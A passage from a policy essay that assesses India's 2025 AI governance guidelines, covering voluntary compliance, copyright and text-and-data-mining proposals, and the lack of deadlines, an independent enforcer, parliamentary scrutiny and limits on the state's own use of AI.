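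Indian policy writers have borrowed from both the European and American approaches. Satish and Syal described the European Commission's original 2021 proposal and, like it, recommended stricter rules where the potential harm is greater. But they rejected uniform rules for AI and preferred to work through India's sector regulators. The 2025 committee focused on uses, as the EU does, but relied mostly on voluntary compliance, which is closer to American practice. It cited the safety commitments that leading American companies made in 2023.

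The committee wanted to avoid "compliance-heavy" requirements such as licences and mandatory approvals unless regulators considered them necessary. MeitY had tried something similar to licensing in March 2024, when it told platforms to get the government's permission before releasing untested AI models in India. Start-ups objected, and MeitY dropped the requirement within about two weeks.

The committee suggested that India consider a copyright exception for text and data mining, which the EU, Japan and Singapore allow to varying degrees. Indian law already allows some copying for private use and research, but this exception does not cover commercial use, so it may not protect a company that trains a model on copyrighted books. A separate government panel on copyright disagreed with the committee. Its first paper, in December 2025, proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers use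 published works but require them to pay royalties.

The case against an early statute is mainly about cost and evidence. The committee thought that burdensome rules could hold back a young industry, and it wanted India to collect data on actual harm before writing new obligations. The cost argument is strongest for small firms, because a start-up that makes a crop advice app in Marathi cannot spread the price of an audit over hundreds of millions of users as a large American company can. Rules copied from Europe might also miss Indian problems. For example, a European list of protected groups might not mention caste.

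Supporters of a statute can answer that the careless companies that cause the most trouble are the least likely to adopt voluntary measures. An Indian law would not have to copy Europe's. The committee's own survey of other countries includes South Korea, whose AI act concentrates on high-impact systems and generative AI and imposes administrative fines. A short Indian law could similarly leave most small firms alone, while covering recruitment and other areas without a strong regulator, which the committee's approach handles poorly.

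Waiting for evidence is also risky, because a voluntary database will be slow to fill and some harms, such as a successful attack on a power grid, are too serious to wait for. On balance, the evidence favours a narrow law over either the 2025 framework or a copy of the EU's law. Vaishnaw's remarks are compatible with a narrow law or with one that does little more than extend the deepfake rules.

### Applying the columns' tests to the guidelines

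The unsigned Takshashila columns of 2019 and 2020 criticised other Indian policies for lacking measurable targets, deadlines, an independent enforcer, parliamentary scrutiny and limits on the state's own use of technology. The same tests are useful for assessing the 2025 guidelines, but the results are not Seth's own assessment, as he is not known to have written about them.

The guidelines mostly lack measurable targets. Their action plan lists tasks such as developing a risk framework, and the expected outcomes include a "culture of voluntary industry compliance". It has no figure for how many companies should publish risk reports or how many systems the AI Safety Institute should test. The government has set a numerical target for the national computing programme, which according to PIB is 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. Safety is harder to measure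 than the number of chips, but the share of large companies that publish a risk report would be easy to measure.

They do better at naming standards, which the 2013 cybersecurity policy failed to do. An annex lists 26 published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, including one on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and five more in development. This is only a partial success, because the committee did not specify which companies should adopt which standards.

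The action plan sorts its tasks into the short, medium and long term but gives no dates. The closest it comes to a deadline is suggesting that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance with the accountability measures in the next 9 to 12 months. That period ended in November 2026, but the wording did not commit the ministry to publishing a schedule. The government had set a firmer date, February 2026, for a second paper on AI and copyright, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the panel had yet to prepare it.

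The guidelines do not create an independent enforcer. The proposed AI Governance Group would consist of ministries, government advisers and regulators. MeitY would both promote the adoption of AI and oversee its regulation, and those aims will sometimes conflict. Sector regulators are a partial exception, because the central bank and the securities regulator have legal powers and experienced staff. A bank that misuses AI therefore faces a greater risk of enforcement than the committee's emphasis on voluntary measures suggests. Companies that sell recruitment software or school tutoring apps face no comparable regulator.

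Parliament has almost no role. The public could comment on the January draft, but Parliament did not vote on the guidelines. Ravindran and colleagues mention parliamentary bodies only as a check on companies, which might have to answer questions about their voluntary efforts. They do not ask the AI Governance Group to report to Parliament on its work. The government amended the IT Rules under its existing powers, so it did not need a new act. A new AI law would have to pass both houses, which would be a clear improvement even if the government's majority made the result almost certain.

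The guidelines are weakest on the state's own use of AI. The principles of fairness and human oversight apply to everyone in theory, and the committee recommended that officials learn to buy and use AI responsibly. But it wanted to strengthen the police's ability to investigate AI crimes without setting any conditions on how the police use AI. The guidelines do not restrict facial recognition or require an assessment before a department automates decisions about welfare benefits. The DPDP Act's exemptions for state agencies also remain in place. Voluntary accountability is particularly weak for a police force because it has no customers who could go elsewhere.

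Satish and Syal's proposal on procurement would have helped, because a department can refuse to buy a system that does not meet its conditions. In October 2026, Vaishnaw described a different procurement reform for the government's use of AI, in which departments would invite bids from a list of selected firms and start-ups. The government could attach conditions on safety and bias to such a list, but Vaishnaw did not announce any.
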